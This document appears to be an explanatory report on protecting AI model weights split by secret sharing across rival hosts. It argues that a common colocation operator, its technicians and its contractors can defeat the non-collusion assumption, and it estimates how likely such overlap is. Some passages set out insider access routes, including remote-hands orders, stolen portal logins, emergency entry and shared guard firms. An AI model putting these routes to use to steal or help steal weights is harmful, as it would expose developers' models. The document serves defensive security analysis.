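# Colocation operators and their staff as a common point of access to split AI model weights

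## What is a colocation operator, and why does it matter to weights split between hosts?

A colocation operator is a company that rents out secured data-center space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own servers. Phone carriers, banks, cloud companies and AI firms all rent this way, often from the same operator and sometimes in the same room. Equinix, a big operator, had more than 10,500 customers at the end of 2025 and ran 280 data centers in 36 countries, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator.

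Colocation matters to one proposal for protecting AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. A developer who needs other companies' machines to run the model can use a method called secret sharing, which splits each weight into random-looking pieces. Each hosting company gets one piece, so no host alone holds anything useful. A hosting company that stores and computes on one piece is called a share holder.

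Splitting the weights protects them only as long as nobody collects enough pieces to rebuild them. Rival hosts can rent space from the same colocation operator, whose technicians then work in the building where both pieces are. This weakens cryptographers' usual argument that nobody will collect enough pieces because the hosts are rivals.

### Who owns and runs what

*Activating the Colo Model* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a typical deal in which the tenant places its own hardware in the operator's building and keeps control of it, while the operator supplies power, cooling, physical security and network connections. *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT*, by the American operator CoreSite, similarly describes the operator as responsible for the facility and the customer as responsible for the racks, the servers and everything on them.

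A colocation operator owns its building or leases it from a landlord (Equinix lists the renewal of its own leases among its business risks). It runs the electrical and cooling plant and the data hall, the large room where the racks stand. Inside the hall, a tenant with many racks may rent a cage, a locked enclosure around its own equipment. Equinix builds cages to order, with steel mesh walls and a rack of patch panels for connections to the outside. Dedicated cameras and biometric hand scanners are optional. A smaller tenant rents a lockable cabinet. Equinix typically puts these cabinets inside a shared cage, so several tenants' machines stand behind one outer door.

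The operator also runs and controls cross-connects, the cables that link tenants in the same building to each other or to telecommunications carriers. Carriers' and tenants' lines come together in a meet-me room, which the operator controls. Britain's National Protective Security Authority warns in *Data centre security for users further information* (2022) that these rooms carry a higher level of risk and need strict access control.

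Operators also sell remote hands, work that their technicians do on a tenant's equipment at the tenant's request. Equinix sells it around the clock under the name Smart Hands, for installation, troubleshooting and remote management. The person who installs a tenant's server may therefore work for the operator. About 6,000 of Equinix's 13,716 employees worked in engineering and operations at the end of 2025, though that figure does not show how many of them are allowed to enter tenants' cages.

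Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes a colocation customer responsible for most of the computing stack, and shifts duties to Equinix as the customer buys additional services. With its managed private cloud, Equinix secures everything up to and including the virtualization layer, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. A host holding a share of the weights that bought such a service would give the operator a way to reach that share through software as well as physically.

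These documents settle who has to patch the server and who is responsible if someone breaks into it, but not who can physically reach it. NPSA tells customers that they are responsible for limiting access to their equipment in the hall, however secure the data center is. Morgan Lewis likewise advises tenants to write access controls, monitoring and audit rights into the contract. This advice would be unnecessary if owning a server kept other people away from it.

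### Cabinet, building or shell

How much the operator handles depends on what the tenant rents. According to Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*, Digital Realty, which owns and operates over 300 data centers, offers everything from a single cabinet with every accommodation provided to a "cold shell", a bare building with a power connection that a large cloud company fits out itself. Wholesale colocation falls between the two, with one tenant leasing an entire facility or a major part of one. According to KXXV's *Quick Reference Guide Data Center Types in the United States*, the operator still owns the facility, and the tenant gets dedicated space on shared infrastructure.

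The table gives the usual pattern. Individual contracts move the lines.

| Layer | Cabinet or cage in a shared hall | Whole hall or building for one tenant | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Power and cooling | Operator | Operator | Operator brings power to the building; tenant installs the rest |
| Hall | Operator, with many tenants inside | Operator owns it, one tenant uses it | Tenant |
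| Cage and rack | Operator often supplies the enclosure, tenant fills it | Tenant | Tenant |
| Server | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Software | Tenant, unless it buys managed services | Tenant | Tenant |

For split weights the first column is the worrying one, because two share holders can end up in the same hall, under the same guards and the same technicians. A shell gives the operator's staff the least reason to be anywhere near a server. Shells seem to be a small part of the trade, at least at this operator. Morningstar reports that it has moved away from them, and in the last quarter of 2025 Digital Realty signed new leases worth about $156 million a year in rent, of which the category that includes shells brought in $0.7 million. Deals of up to one megawatt and deals above one megawatt split the rest almost evenly. (That is a single quarter, and it counts only the company's own share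 of its joint ventures.)

### Who the tenants are

The biggest tenants are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google. They own enormous data centers but often rent space too. In a 2025 survey of data-center managers by the Uptime Institute (2025), an industry research and certification body, 62% of colocation providers hosted hyperscalers, with 44% of facility space allocated to them. Equinix develops and operates a separate line of buildings for these customers through joint ventures.

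Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Converge Digest's *Defining the NeoCloud Era* places them between the hyperscalers and the colocation operators. CoreWeave, the largest, relied on the operators CyrusOne and Switch to deploy quickly before it expanded its own campuses, and in May 2025 the operator Aligned announced that the neocloud Lambda would run its platform in Aligned's new data center in Plano, Texas, the Uptime Institute reports.

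ABI Research's *Leading Neocloud Companies* sorts neoclouds into firms that build data centers, firms that use colocation, and firms that own no physical infrastructure and rent GPU capacity from hyperscalers or others. A developer who gives one share of the weights to a hyperscaler and the other to a neocloud that owns no infrastructure should ask whose GPUs the neocloud rents. If they belong to the same hyperscaler, both shares are on one company's hardware, and the colocation operator is a secondary concern.

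Enterprises such as banks and manufacturers fill much of the remaining space. They are unlikely to hold a share of the weights, but they matter here as neighbours because their staff and contractors come and go in the shared halls.

### How secret sharing splits a weight

Suppose a developer has stored a weight as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the number is 37. (Weights are usually fractions, but a developer can scale them up and drop the fractional part to get whole numbers.) The arithmetic is modulo 256, so counting returns to 0 after 255.

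To split a weight of 37, the developer draws a random number, say 200, and gives it to host A. Host B gets 93, because 200 + 93 = 293 and 293 − 256 = 37. Host A doesn't know B's number, which could be anything from 0 to 255 with equal probability, so every possible weight is as likely as it was before A saw its share. More computing power does not help A, because its share alone contains no information about the weight. The same is true for B.

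The hosts can calculate on shares without putting them together. Suppose a second weight, 50, is split into shares of 120 for A and 186 for B. A adds its two shares, 200 + 120 = 320, which wraps to 64. B adds 93 + 186 = 279, which wraps to 23. These results add up to 87, the sum of 37 and 50, although neither host saw either weight.

Multiplication is harder, and running a neural network is largely multiplication. In the common methods, the hosts have to exchange masked messages during the computation. Li and Zhang (2026) write that these exchanges cause long delays and heavy bandwidth use when the servers are far apart. *Silent Guardians*, their paper, presents a scheme that hides a decision-tree model from the two clouds that evaluate it and avoids the exchanges with a more elaborate kind of secret sharing. Hosts that keep the common methods have a practical reason to be close together,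 and a cross-connect inside one operator's building is about the shortest link two companies can have.

A split in which both hosts must contribute is 2-of-2. In the general form, k-of-n, there are n shares, and any k of them rebuild the weights while any k − 1 reveal nothing. The standard construction is Shamir's, which *PRISM* (Li, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes along with the additive kind above. The secret becomes the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random, and each host gets the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point.

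For 2-of-3 the polynomial is a straight line. This method needs division, so the arithmetic is done modulo a prime, here 257. The developer picks a random slope, say 100, which makes the line 37 + 100x. The three hosts receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 137, 237 and 80 (337 wraps to 80). Any two points determine the line, so hosts 1 and 2 can subtract their values to get the slope, 100, and then subtract that from 137 to get 37. One point doesn't narrow down the starting value, because for every possible starting value exactly one line passes through that point.

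Three-party protocols often get the same 2-of-3 property more simply, with replicated secret sharing. The developer splits 37 into three additive pieces, for example 200, 150 and 199, which add up to 549, or 37 after wrapping twice. Host 1 gets the first and second pieces, host 2 the second and third, and host 3 the third and first. Each host lacks one piece and so knows nothing about the original value, but any two hosts together have all three pieces.

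Doubling the storage makes multiplication easier. Multiplying two secrets, each split into three pieces, produces nine small products, and for each product some host already holds both factors. Storing the extra pieces also lets the weights survive the loss of one host. But it makes theft easier, because a thief can get the weights from any of three pairs of hosts, while a 2-of-2 split has only one pair.

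### Why cryptographers expect hosts not to collude

All of these schemes assume non-collusion, meaning that no one ever gets hold of k shares. Li, Ghosh and colleagues call this a general requirement of protocols based on secret sharing, and their own version is that fewer than half of the servers ever collude. Cryptography cannot guarantee the assumption, so its defenders have to argue for it on other grounds, usually in a paragraph about business.

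*MORSE* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that two servers belonging to different cloud companies will not collude. A company that hands over its share also gives its competitor proof that it leaked a customer's data. The competitor can then invoke privacy law against it and take its market share. Each company faces this risk if it goes first, so neither does. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition scheme for two servers, uses the same reasoning about evidence and lost business to conclude that collusion between different providers is "unrealistic".

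Li, Ghosh and colleagues count the law and jurisdictional boundaries, alongside economic interest, as barriers to collusion, and recommend putting the servers on different clouds. Li and Zhang name Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as a suitable pair. In *P2RAG*, a system for searching private documents, Ming, Wang and colleagues (2026) borrow a passage from 2011 in which Microsoft researchers wrote that collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or against the parties' conflicting interests. The researchers added that outside attackers may break into the two systems separately and still have no chance to coordinate.

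These claims about incentives are plausible but not based on measurement, and they are stronger for some secrets than for others. Deng and colleagues' argument depends on the company that receives the stolen share preferring to report its rival rather than keep the secret. That seems a safe assumption for a customer's spreadsheet, but the complete weights of a leading AI model might be worth more to a cloud company than anything it could win by reporting. One of the schemes, *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019), covers private look-ups in the public logs of the certificates that identify websites. It concedes that two non-colluding servers are "perhaps unrealistic in many domains", but makes an exception for these logs because many competing companies, such as Google and Symantec, already provide the service.

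Still, the argument is decent for two large, well-known clouds, because companies of that size rarely have a good reason to conspire with a direct competitor against a customer.

### Why a common operator needs no agreement

Deng and colleagues define collusion as the servers revealing their shares to one another. Suppose two share holders, fierce competitors, each rent a cage from the same colocation operator. This makes it a common operator, meaning a company whose buildings house machines of two or more share holders. If a member of its staff extracts the share from a server in each cage, the non-collusion assumption fails even though neither host has revealed anything to anyone. Neither host receives incriminating evidence about the other, and the hosts might never find out.

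Most of the published reasons for splitting weights between two hosts no longer hold when both rent space from the same colocation operator. The hosts are still rivals, but that makes no difference, because the operator sells to both and competes with neither. Its neutrality makes rivals comfortable sharing a building. An attacker no longer has to coordinate two break-ins, because one person can do both. Two cages in the same hall are also in the same jurisdiction, and even when the cages are in different countries, one company runs both sites.

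Theft by a technician is still a crime, and an operator caught stealing from tenants would lose many of them. These risks restrain the company, but they have less effect on an employee who has debts or is also paid by someone else, and they work only if someone notices the theft. Someone who can reach a server is also still far from reading the share of the weights on it, since locks, cameras and encryption can all stand in the way.

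Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance each year of stealing the share held by any one host. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both shares in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But if the most likely thief is an insider at an operator both hosts use, and an insider who can steal from one cage can steal from the other, the chance is close to 1 in 100, about the same as with no split. Adding hosts does not necessarily help. A 2-of-3 split has the same weakness if two of the three hosts rent from the same operator. More generally, the weakness exists whenever one operator's buildings hold at least k shares, where k is the number needed to reconstruct the weights.

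## How likely are two share holders to use the same operator?

The likelihood depends mostly on who the share holders are. The largest cloud companies own most of their data centers, so two of them seldom rent from the same colocation operator. Neoclouds and smaller cloud companies rent nearly all of theirs, so two of them probably have at least one operator in common. Operators rarely publish which tenants are in which buildings, so any estimate has to start from market totals and what operators tell their investors.

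### How much the hosts rent

Ten leading hyperscalers had about a third of their live capacity in colocation facilities at the end of 2025, according to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026). Microsoft rented about 40% of its capacity, Amazon Web Services 30%, Google 20% and Meta 12%. Oracle, CoreWeave, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent rented all or nearly all of theirs.

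Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, which covers the major cloud and internet companies as a whole, gives a somewhat higher figure for the rented part, a little over 40%. By its count, hyperscalers run 48% of the world's data-center capacity, so the capacity they lease is about a fifth of the world total. Other companies' colocation space makes up another fifth.

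The two firms disagree about the trend. DC Byte's figures show the colocation share of hyperscale capacity nearly doubling over eight years, from about one-sixth. Synergy's 2018 figures, which appear in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*, put leased hyperscale space at 10% of world capacity and owned hyperscale space at 12%. Leased space was therefore about 45% of hyperscale capacity, and by Synergy's count that share has since fallen slightly. The firms may disagree because they track different sets of companies and because a leased building is not always a colocation facility.

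Colocation makes up about 44% of the capacity that DC Byte's ten companies have committed to or are building. Synergy Research Group expects the capacity that hyperscalers own in the US to double within two years (*Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*, 2026). Both could be right, since owned and rented space are growing together. The big four still own most of the capacity they run, though most of the smaller companies don't.

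### Tenants of one landlord

The best public evidence of overlap is Digital Realty's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator that lists the operator's twenty largest customers at the end of 2025 and the number of locations each one rents. Those twenty account for 50.9% of its recurring revenue, and the top three for about 26%. The last column below divides revenue by locations to give a rough idea of typical deployment size.

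| Customer | Locations | Yearly revenue ($ million) | Revenue per location ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fortune 50 Software Company" | 76 | 547 | 7.2 |
| "Global Cloud Provider" | 64 | 213 | 3.3 |
| Meta | 49 | 73 | 1.5 |
| Oracle | 42 | 424 | 10.1 |
| IBM | 34 | 110 | 3.2 |
| Equinix | 14 | 96 | 6.8 |
| "Specialized Cloud Provider" | 4 | 62 | 15.4 |

Oracle, IBM, Meta and at least one large unnamed cloud company all rent from one operator. A developer who gave one share to Oracle and another to IBM would have to worry about that operator, though the two shares would not necessarily be in the same building.

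Seven of Digital Realty's customers rent 355 locations between them: the five in the table other than Equinix and the specialised cloud provider, plus a "Fortune 25 Tech Company" with 57 locations and a "Social Content Platform" with 33. The customer list covers only the part of the portfolio that Digital Realty manages, which has 261 data centers, and the whole company has 329 buildings. If a location means a building, some of these seven customers must share one.

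We can only guess how often the software company and the global cloud provider use the same data center. If each had chosen its sites at random from the 261 data centers, they would share about 19 (76 × 64 ÷ 261). The real number could be higher because tenants want the same few cities, or lower because a large tenant often takes a whole building.

Tenants in the same building may still use different halls, and Digital Realty's list does not show which halls they use. Its revenue figures do allow a rough estimate of how much power each tenant rents. Rent on existing leases above one megawatt averages $132 per kilowatt per month, or about $1.6 million per megawatt per year. At that price, the specialised cloud provider rents something like ten megawatts per location, and a tenant of that size probably has halls to itself. Meta's average is below one megawatt, which looks more like network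 equipment or a small outpost than a place to run large models.

Leases above one megawatt account for about 81% of the kilowatts that Digital Realty has under lease, counting only its own share of joint ventures. A share holder with a lease that large could still be in the same room as other tenants, separated only by a mesh wall. A rack of current AI servers can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so one megawatt may power fewer than ten racks.

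Overlap is hard to check from the list because Digital Realty describes nine of its twenty largest customers without naming them, including the specialised cloud provider, which might well be a neocloud. The list also includes Equinix, a rival operator that rents 14 locations from Digital Realty. A developer could pick one host that rents from Equinix and another that rents from Digital Realty, believing the operators are independent, when Digital Realty owns the buildings that house both. How much access Digital Realty would have to Equinix's halls depends on the lease, since Equinix runs them itself.

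### Tenants of one building

Tenants overlap more closely at Equinix, because its main business is bringing them together in the same building. It tells investors that a customer's suppliers and partners benefit from moving into the same data centers and connecting directly, which attracts more customers. It reports more than 500,000 interconnections among its customers, and it includes model providers and neoclouds in what it calls its AI ecosystem. No customer accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, so it relies on many moderate-sized tenants.

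AI companies are a growing part of this. The trade publication Capacity reports that AI workloads drove about 60% of the largest deals Equinix closed in the fourth quarter of 2025.

However, many of these tenants' machines would be no use to a thief of weights. Large clouds keep on-ramps in Equinix buildings so that customers can connect directly to their networks. An on-ramp is mostly routers, and the servers that hold customers' data are usually elsewhere. Two clouds with on-ramps in the same meet-me room share an operator, but neither would normally keep a model's weights there. A developer therefore needs to know where the specific servers holding its shares are, not just which cities both hosts operate in.

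Equinix lists 23 of the sites in its data-center count as xScale, its separate line of buildings for hyperscalers. These sites have far fewer tenants each, but Equinix operates all of them, so two hyperscalers at xScale sites would share an operator without having a bank or a phone carrier as a neighbour.

### Neoclouds and buildings for one tenant

CoreWeave is an obvious candidate to hold a share, since nine of the ten leading model providers use it, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. The report gives its active power as more than 850 megawatts across 43 data centers. That averages about 20 megawatts per site, which is twice the estimate for Digital Realty's specialised cloud provider and enough to fill a large building.

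CoreWeave rents nearly everything, so almost all of those sites have a landlord. The Uptime Institute named CyrusOne and Switch as operators for CoreWeave, and Aligned for Lambda. The two lists don't overlap, so they document no case of two neoclouds in the same building, but the companies could still share one at their other sites.

CoreWeave also reports that it is diversifying its portfolio of providers, which makes sense for a company that doesn't want one landlord's delays to hold it up. Diversifying has mixed effects on the security of split weights. Each landlord houses a smaller fraction of CoreWeave's sites, so a theft at one landlord touches fewer of them, but CoreWeave becomes more likely to have a landlord in common with another host.

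The trend towards single-tenant buildings makes it less likely that two share holders will be in the same building. DC Byte notes that operators now announce campuses of a size that once only owner-occupiers built. At the end of 2025 Digital Realty was building 348 megawatts in Northern Virginia, and tenants had already leased 86% of it. An operator that builds to order for one large customer has little reason to mix tenants in a hall. If AI inference keeps moving into such buildings, fewer technicians will be able to walk from one share holder's cage to another's. But the same operator may still run both share holders' buildings, and its managers, security systems and contractors may cover both.

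### The odds for two hosts placed at random

A simple model shows how much of this matters. Suppose that every host rents, and that each site is placed at random among the operators. Let p₁ be the fraction of sites that the first operator houses, p₂ the fraction for the second, and so on. The chance that two random sites are both with the first operator is p₁ × p₁. Adding this up over all operators gives the chance that the two sites share one:

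p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

With illustrative fractions of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and the remaining quarter spread over many tiny operators, the sum of squares is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01, or about 0.16. The tiny operators add almost nothing, since two random sites rarely use the same one.

The fractions are made up, and the real ones depend on the city and the size of the lease. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is, and here too it rises with concentration. An operator with half the market would alone contribute 0.25.

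Hosts that own buildings do better, because a site that its host owns has no colocation operator. If a host rents only a fraction of its capacity, its chance of sharing an operator shrinks in proportion. The table applies DC Byte's rented shares to the illustrative 0.16, treating each share of capacity as the chance that a given site is rented. (The last two columns assume four sites per host.)

| Pair of share holders | Chance that both sites are rented | Chance of a common operator | Expected shared pairs, same split copied everywhere | Expected shared pairs, fresh split for each pair |
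|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS and Google | 6% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| AWS and Microsoft | 12% | 2% | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Microsoft and CoreWeave | 40% | 6.5% | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | 100% | 16% | 2.6 | 0.65 |

The choice of hosts affects this likelihood far more than anything else does. Li and Zhang suggested Amazon and Microsoft because they are commercial rivals, and the pair is also a fairly good choice for avoiding a shared operator. Oracle and CoreWeave are just as much rivals, but they are about eight times as likely as Amazon and Microsoft to have a common operator at any given pair of sites.

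### Copied and fresh splits

A developer with many users needs the model at more than one site. If it uses four sites at host A and four at host B, the number of dangerous pairs depends on how it prepares the shares.

The easy way is to split the weights once and send each host's share to all of its sites. In the earlier example, a weight of 37 became 200 for host A and 93 for host B, so all four of A's sites hold 200 and all four of B's hold 93. A thief who takes A's share from a site in Ohio and B's from a site in Frankfurt can add them and get 37. Any of A's four copies works with any of B's four, which makes 16 pairs. Each pair has a 0.16 chance of sharing an operator, so the expected number of such pairs is 16 × 0.16, or about 2.6.

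The alternative is to pair each site of A with one site of B and split the weights afresh for each pair. The first pair might hold 200 and 93, and the second 10 and 27. Both add up to 37 modulo 256, but a thief who combines 200 from the first pair with 27 from the second gets 227, which reveals nothing about the weight. Only the four matching pairs of shares reveal the weights, so the expected number of such pairs with a common operator is 4 × 0.16, or about 0.65.

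In this model, if two hosts rent everything and use copied shares, the chance that at least one matching pair of shares sits with the same operator is about 87%. Fresh splits lower that chance to about 51%.

Using separate shares for each pair of sites also makes daily operation harder. If host A's site in the second pair goes down, host B's site in that pair can't run the model, because its shares don't fit any other site's. With copied shares, any of host B's sites can take over. The developer also has to generate and deliver a separate set of random-looking pieces for every pair, each at least as large as the model. An engineer who thinks mainly about reliability will be tempted to copy the shares.

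Using more operators makes copied shares riskier. Suppose host A spreads its four sites over the four larger operators in the example, which together house 75% of all rented sites. Any single site of host B then has a 75% chance of being with an operator that also houses a copy of A's share. Under fresh splits, spreading the sites does not change the expected number of dangerous pairs, because each of B's sites is exposed only if it shares an operator with its own partner.

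### Why random placement is a doubtful premise

The model assumes that hosts choose operators independently. In practice, many hosts want power, land and network links in the same places. Digital Realty has 31 of its 261 managed data centers in Northern Virginia, and those 31 carry about 30% of the electrical load across its managed data centers. Two hosts that both need a site near Washington have far fewer operators to choose from than two hosts that can locate anywhere in the world.

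Suppose three operators hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a local market. Two sites chosen there at random share an operator with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, more than double the figure for the wider market.

Some factors make a shared operator less likely. A hyperscaler with its own building doesn't share it with other hosts, and a host seeking a discount may bargain with several operators and end up at a site its competitors don't use. A developer can also ask who operates each site and reject a pair with the same operator. But the usual process of choosing a data center gives two hosts no reason to avoid each other, and one feature of split weights draws them together.

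### Why share holders want to be close

Hosts that multiply shared numbers have to exchange messages, and a standard method shows why.

Suppose the hosts hold shares of 37 and 50 and want shares of their product. All arithmetic is again modulo 256. Beforehand, someone gives them shares of two random numbers, say 100 and 7, and shares of those numbers' product, 700, which wraps to 188. Neither host knows any of these three numbers. Each host subtracts its shares of the random numbers from its shares of the secrets, and the two hosts then exchange and combine the results. They learn that 37 − 100 wraps to 193 and that 50 − 7 = 43. These values reveal nothing about the secrets, because the 100 and the 7 were random and the hosts never use them again.

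The product of the secrets equals 188 + 193 × 7 + 43 × 100 + 193 × 43, which is 58 modulo 256. This matches the direct calculation, since 37 × 50 = 1,850, which is also 58 modulo 256. Each host can compute its share of this sum alone, because 193 and 43 are now public and the hosts have shares of 7, 100 and 188. The hosts communicated only once, to swap masked values.

The hosts can do millions of multiplications in one swap if none depends on another's result. They can do this within a single step of a language model but not across steps, because the model passes its data through dozens of layers and each layer needs the previous one's output. Within a layer, the operations between the large multiplications need the most swaps. These include comparing numbers, taking exponentials and dividing, and the hosts have to build each of them from a chain of small multiplications, done one after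 another.

Suppose a protocol needs 50 swaps per layer and the model has 80 layers. Each token, meaning a word or piece of a word that the model produces, then takes 4,000 swaps in sequence. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so even with perfect equipment the hosts wait this long for every token:

| Distance between the hosts | Delay per swap | Waiting time per token |
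|---|---|---|
| 100 meters (one building) | 0.0005 milliseconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 20 kilometers (one city) | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 400 kilometers (nearby cities) | 2 milliseconds | 8 seconds |
| 4,000 kilometers (across the US) | 20 milliseconds | 80 seconds |

Real networks add switching and processing time, which accounts for most of the delay inside a building. The number of swaps also varies a lot between protocols, and a scheme that trades swaps for more computation, as Li and Zhang's does for decision trees, would reduce the effect of distance. But the pattern holds for any protocol with thousands of sequential swaps. For a 300-token reply, waiting alone takes about two minutes across a city and more than six hours across a continent. Serving many users at once keeps the machines busy during the waits but doesn't make any reply arrive sooner.

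A developer who wants usable speed needs the two hosts to be at least in the same city, but latency alone does not require the same building. Two operators on opposite sides of a business park are a few kilometers apart, and the delay over that distance is small compared with the rest of a slow protocol's running time.

Convenience as well as speed draws the hosts into one operator's buildings. Equinix sells cross-connects within a building and links between its own data centers in the same city, while a line to a rival operator's building means dealing with a second operator and usually a carrier too. Bandwidth matters as well as delay because the hosts exchange masked copies of large arrays, and a short private cable is the easiest way to get it.

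### What proximity does to the odds

Proximity undermines the main advantage of fresh splits. Only the pairs of sites that work together matter under fresh splits, and latency pushes those sites into the same city. With the 0.38 from the three-operator city, the expected number of matching pairs that share an operator rises from 0.65 to about 1.5 out of four. If the hosts take the operator's cross-connect at every site, all four matching pairs share an operator.

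Copying the shares increases the risk further. Each of the four pairs of sites that work together has a 0.38 chance of using the same operator, and each of the twelve pairs in different cities has the original 0.16 chance, so about 3.5 pairs would be expected to have a common operator. The hosts may not have chosen or even noticed a common operator among the twelve, because the sites in those pairs never exchange messages.

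## What can the operator's staff reach, and what do cages, cameras and escorts stop?

An operator's technicians can reach most of the servers in a building, usually because the tenants have asked them to. Cages, locks and escort rules keep strangers out and make it hard for one tenant to reach another's machines, but they do much less to stop the operator's own staff. A tenant can add its own barriers, though the operator normally keeps some way in for emergencies.

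### A remote-hands job from start to finish

Suppose a share holder rents a private cage from Equinix, a disk drive in one of its servers fails, and the holder's nearest engineer is a flight away. One of the holder's employees can use Equinix's customer portal to order Smart Hands, a service in which an Equinix technician does the work. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* gives the steps. An employee with permission to place such orders picks the type of work, the building and the cage, describes the job and attaches any instructions. The employee can ask the technician to phone before starting and after finishing, and they can exchange messages during the work or, at some sites, talk by video.

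Each order covers a single cage, so a technician has a reason to enter two share holders' cages only when there is an order for each. The same technician may handle both orders in one shift.

Equinix's technicians can access a share holder's equipment without anyone from the share holder opening the door. In *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023*, a post on Equinix's blog, Langer and Aslam explain that creating a request automatically authorises the technicians to access the customer's equipment. They mean this as reassurance, because the permission comes from the customer and not from Equinix. But a thief with a stolen portal login could authorise access in the same way.

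Other operators differ in how they check who is asking. Under its *Policies & Procedures* (2023), the North American operator Cologix refuses access requests by email. If someone phones to arrange building access, Cologix calls back on a number already in its database. Steadfast, a smaller operator, is looser. Under its *Colocation Policies*, anyone on the tenant's access list can order work unless the tenant has specifically restricted that person. A junior engineer who was added to the list to replace one cable may therefore be able to send a technician to a rack.

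The technician still has to get through the cage door and the cabinet lock, so operators hold keys, cards or codes of their own. Equinix's job advert *IBX Customer Operations Technician IV* lists assigning locks and keys, including customers' keys, among the duties (IBX is Equinix's name for its data centers). Cologix requires tenants who bring their own cabinets to hand over a copy of the keys, and offers to store keys for tenants who don't want to take them off the site. Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments* requires tenants who add a card reader to a cage to give Equinix two cards.

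At the rack, the technician can do nearly anything the tenant's own engineer could do by hand. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists installing, replacing and removing disk drives, memory and interface cards, restarting servers, moving cables and recording serial numbers. *Order Types* lists bigger jobs, including removing up to 100 rack units of equipment (more than two full racks), swapping backup tapes on a schedule, packing machines for shipping, and photographing the cage without the tenant present. Equinix also offers a "remote console", in which a technician uses an Equinix-owned laptop to give the tenant live access to its equipment. Anything the tenant's engineer types in such a session, including passwords, would presumably pass through that laptop.

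Fairygodboss' *Data Center Customer Operations Technician II*, another Equinix job advert, lists keeping notes and records of finished work in the ticketing system among the technician's duties. The share holder can see the order in its history, reopen it if something is wrong, and fill in a survey about the service. To ship equipment out of the building, the share holder submits a separate ticket, which a guard checks before the equipment leaves. The share holder can also order a report of who entered its cage and when.

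Equinix or its staff produce every item in that record. The share holder can confirm remotely that the new drive works, but unless someone watched, it can't confirm that the technician did nothing else.

Equinix states in its *Privacy Statement* that it does not access or process data on customers' colocated equipment in any manner. That may well be true of the company, but a promise about conduct does not change the physical opportunity a technician has while holding a failed drive.

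### Entry without an order

Staff also enter cages when the tenant has ordered nothing. Equinix's *Other operational changes* (2026), a notice to customers, makes this the default. Unless a tenant has applied a restriction, Equinix won't ask permission to enter a cage or cabinet for routine maintenance, such as testing the fire system or replacing a light. The same goes for service orders and installations. (The notice mentions a transition, so it may cover only some sites.)

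A tenant can change the default by ordering a space restriction, which limits when and how Equinix's staff and vendors may enter. Equinix's *Space Restrictions* lists six standard types and a negotiated one. The weakest only requires Equinix to notify the tenant when someone enters. Another requires a valid ticket for each entry, and a stricter one requires the tenant's approval each time. A tenant can also close the space during set hours, such as stock-market trading hours, or for a single event.

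A share holder should want to approve each entry. The ticket rule is much weaker, because a technician with a legitimate job in the cage already has a ticket. But approval requires the tenant to provide a contact who answers day and night, and the promised completion time for a job runs only from when the tenant lets Equinix's staff in. Equinix can also refuse a restriction it considers impractical at a particular site.

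No restriction applies in an emergency. Equinix's staff enter immediately and notify the tenant afterwards. Requests from law enforcement bypass restrictions too.

Staff on the spot presumably decide, at least at first, what counts as an emergency. A dishonest employee could wait for a real emergency or cause one. NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) advises against wireless fire detectors and similar connected systems because an attacker could trigger them to help with a second attack. There is also less paperwork in an emergency. Centersquare's *Data Center Work Rules*, which apply to vendors and contractors, let the site manager grant temporary emergency access verbally and put it in writing later.

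Lesser events also give people a reason to be inside a cage. Cologix's rules let it remove cardboard and disconnected or unused equipment from a tenant's cage without notice. QTS (2024), an American operator, reserves the right to inspect leased space, subject to the terms of the lease. Equinix's patrols close any cabinet they find open and tell the tenant. These rules are sensible in a building where a fire could take down hundreds of companies.

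Many of these people don't work for the operator. NPSA's *People risks for users* (2023) describes data centers where the operator has relatively few of its own staff on site and contractors do the guarding, cleaning and maintenance. Equinix uses outside vendors to help manage the physical infrastructure at each site. Its guards go through background and criminal checks, and it runs intrusion tests at its sites without warning staff. Digital Realty has its raised floors cleaned weekly, typically by the building's janitorial contractor, according to a contract clause in Law Insider's *Raised Access Floor Systems Sample Clauses*.

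Even when the holders of split weights choose different operators, contractors can create a common point of access, because two operators in one city may well hire the same guarding or cleaning company. Cleaners normally have far less access than technicians, and guards usually have no reason to work inside a server. But guards control doors and watch screens, so a firm that guards both buildings might be able to let an accomplice into both.

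### The meet-me room

Cologix requires every connection a tenant orders to pass through its meet-me room and manages all the cabling outside the tenant's own cage or cabinet. It also forbids tenants to link to each other by Wi-Fi or a cellular network, so two tenants holding shares of the weights in a Cologix building have no direct route that avoids Cologix's staff.

NPSA's *Data Centre Security* tells operators to search people entering and leaving meet-me rooms. It also lets operators hide the room's security arrangements from customers, as long as they give assurances about those arrangements during tendering. This secrecy helps protect against a hostile tenant, but it also means that honest tenants have to rely on the operator's word.

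A tap in the meet-me room need not expose the weights. In the earlier multiplication example, the hosts combined their masked messages to get 193 and 43. A tapper would learn the same two numbers, which reveal nothing about the weights.

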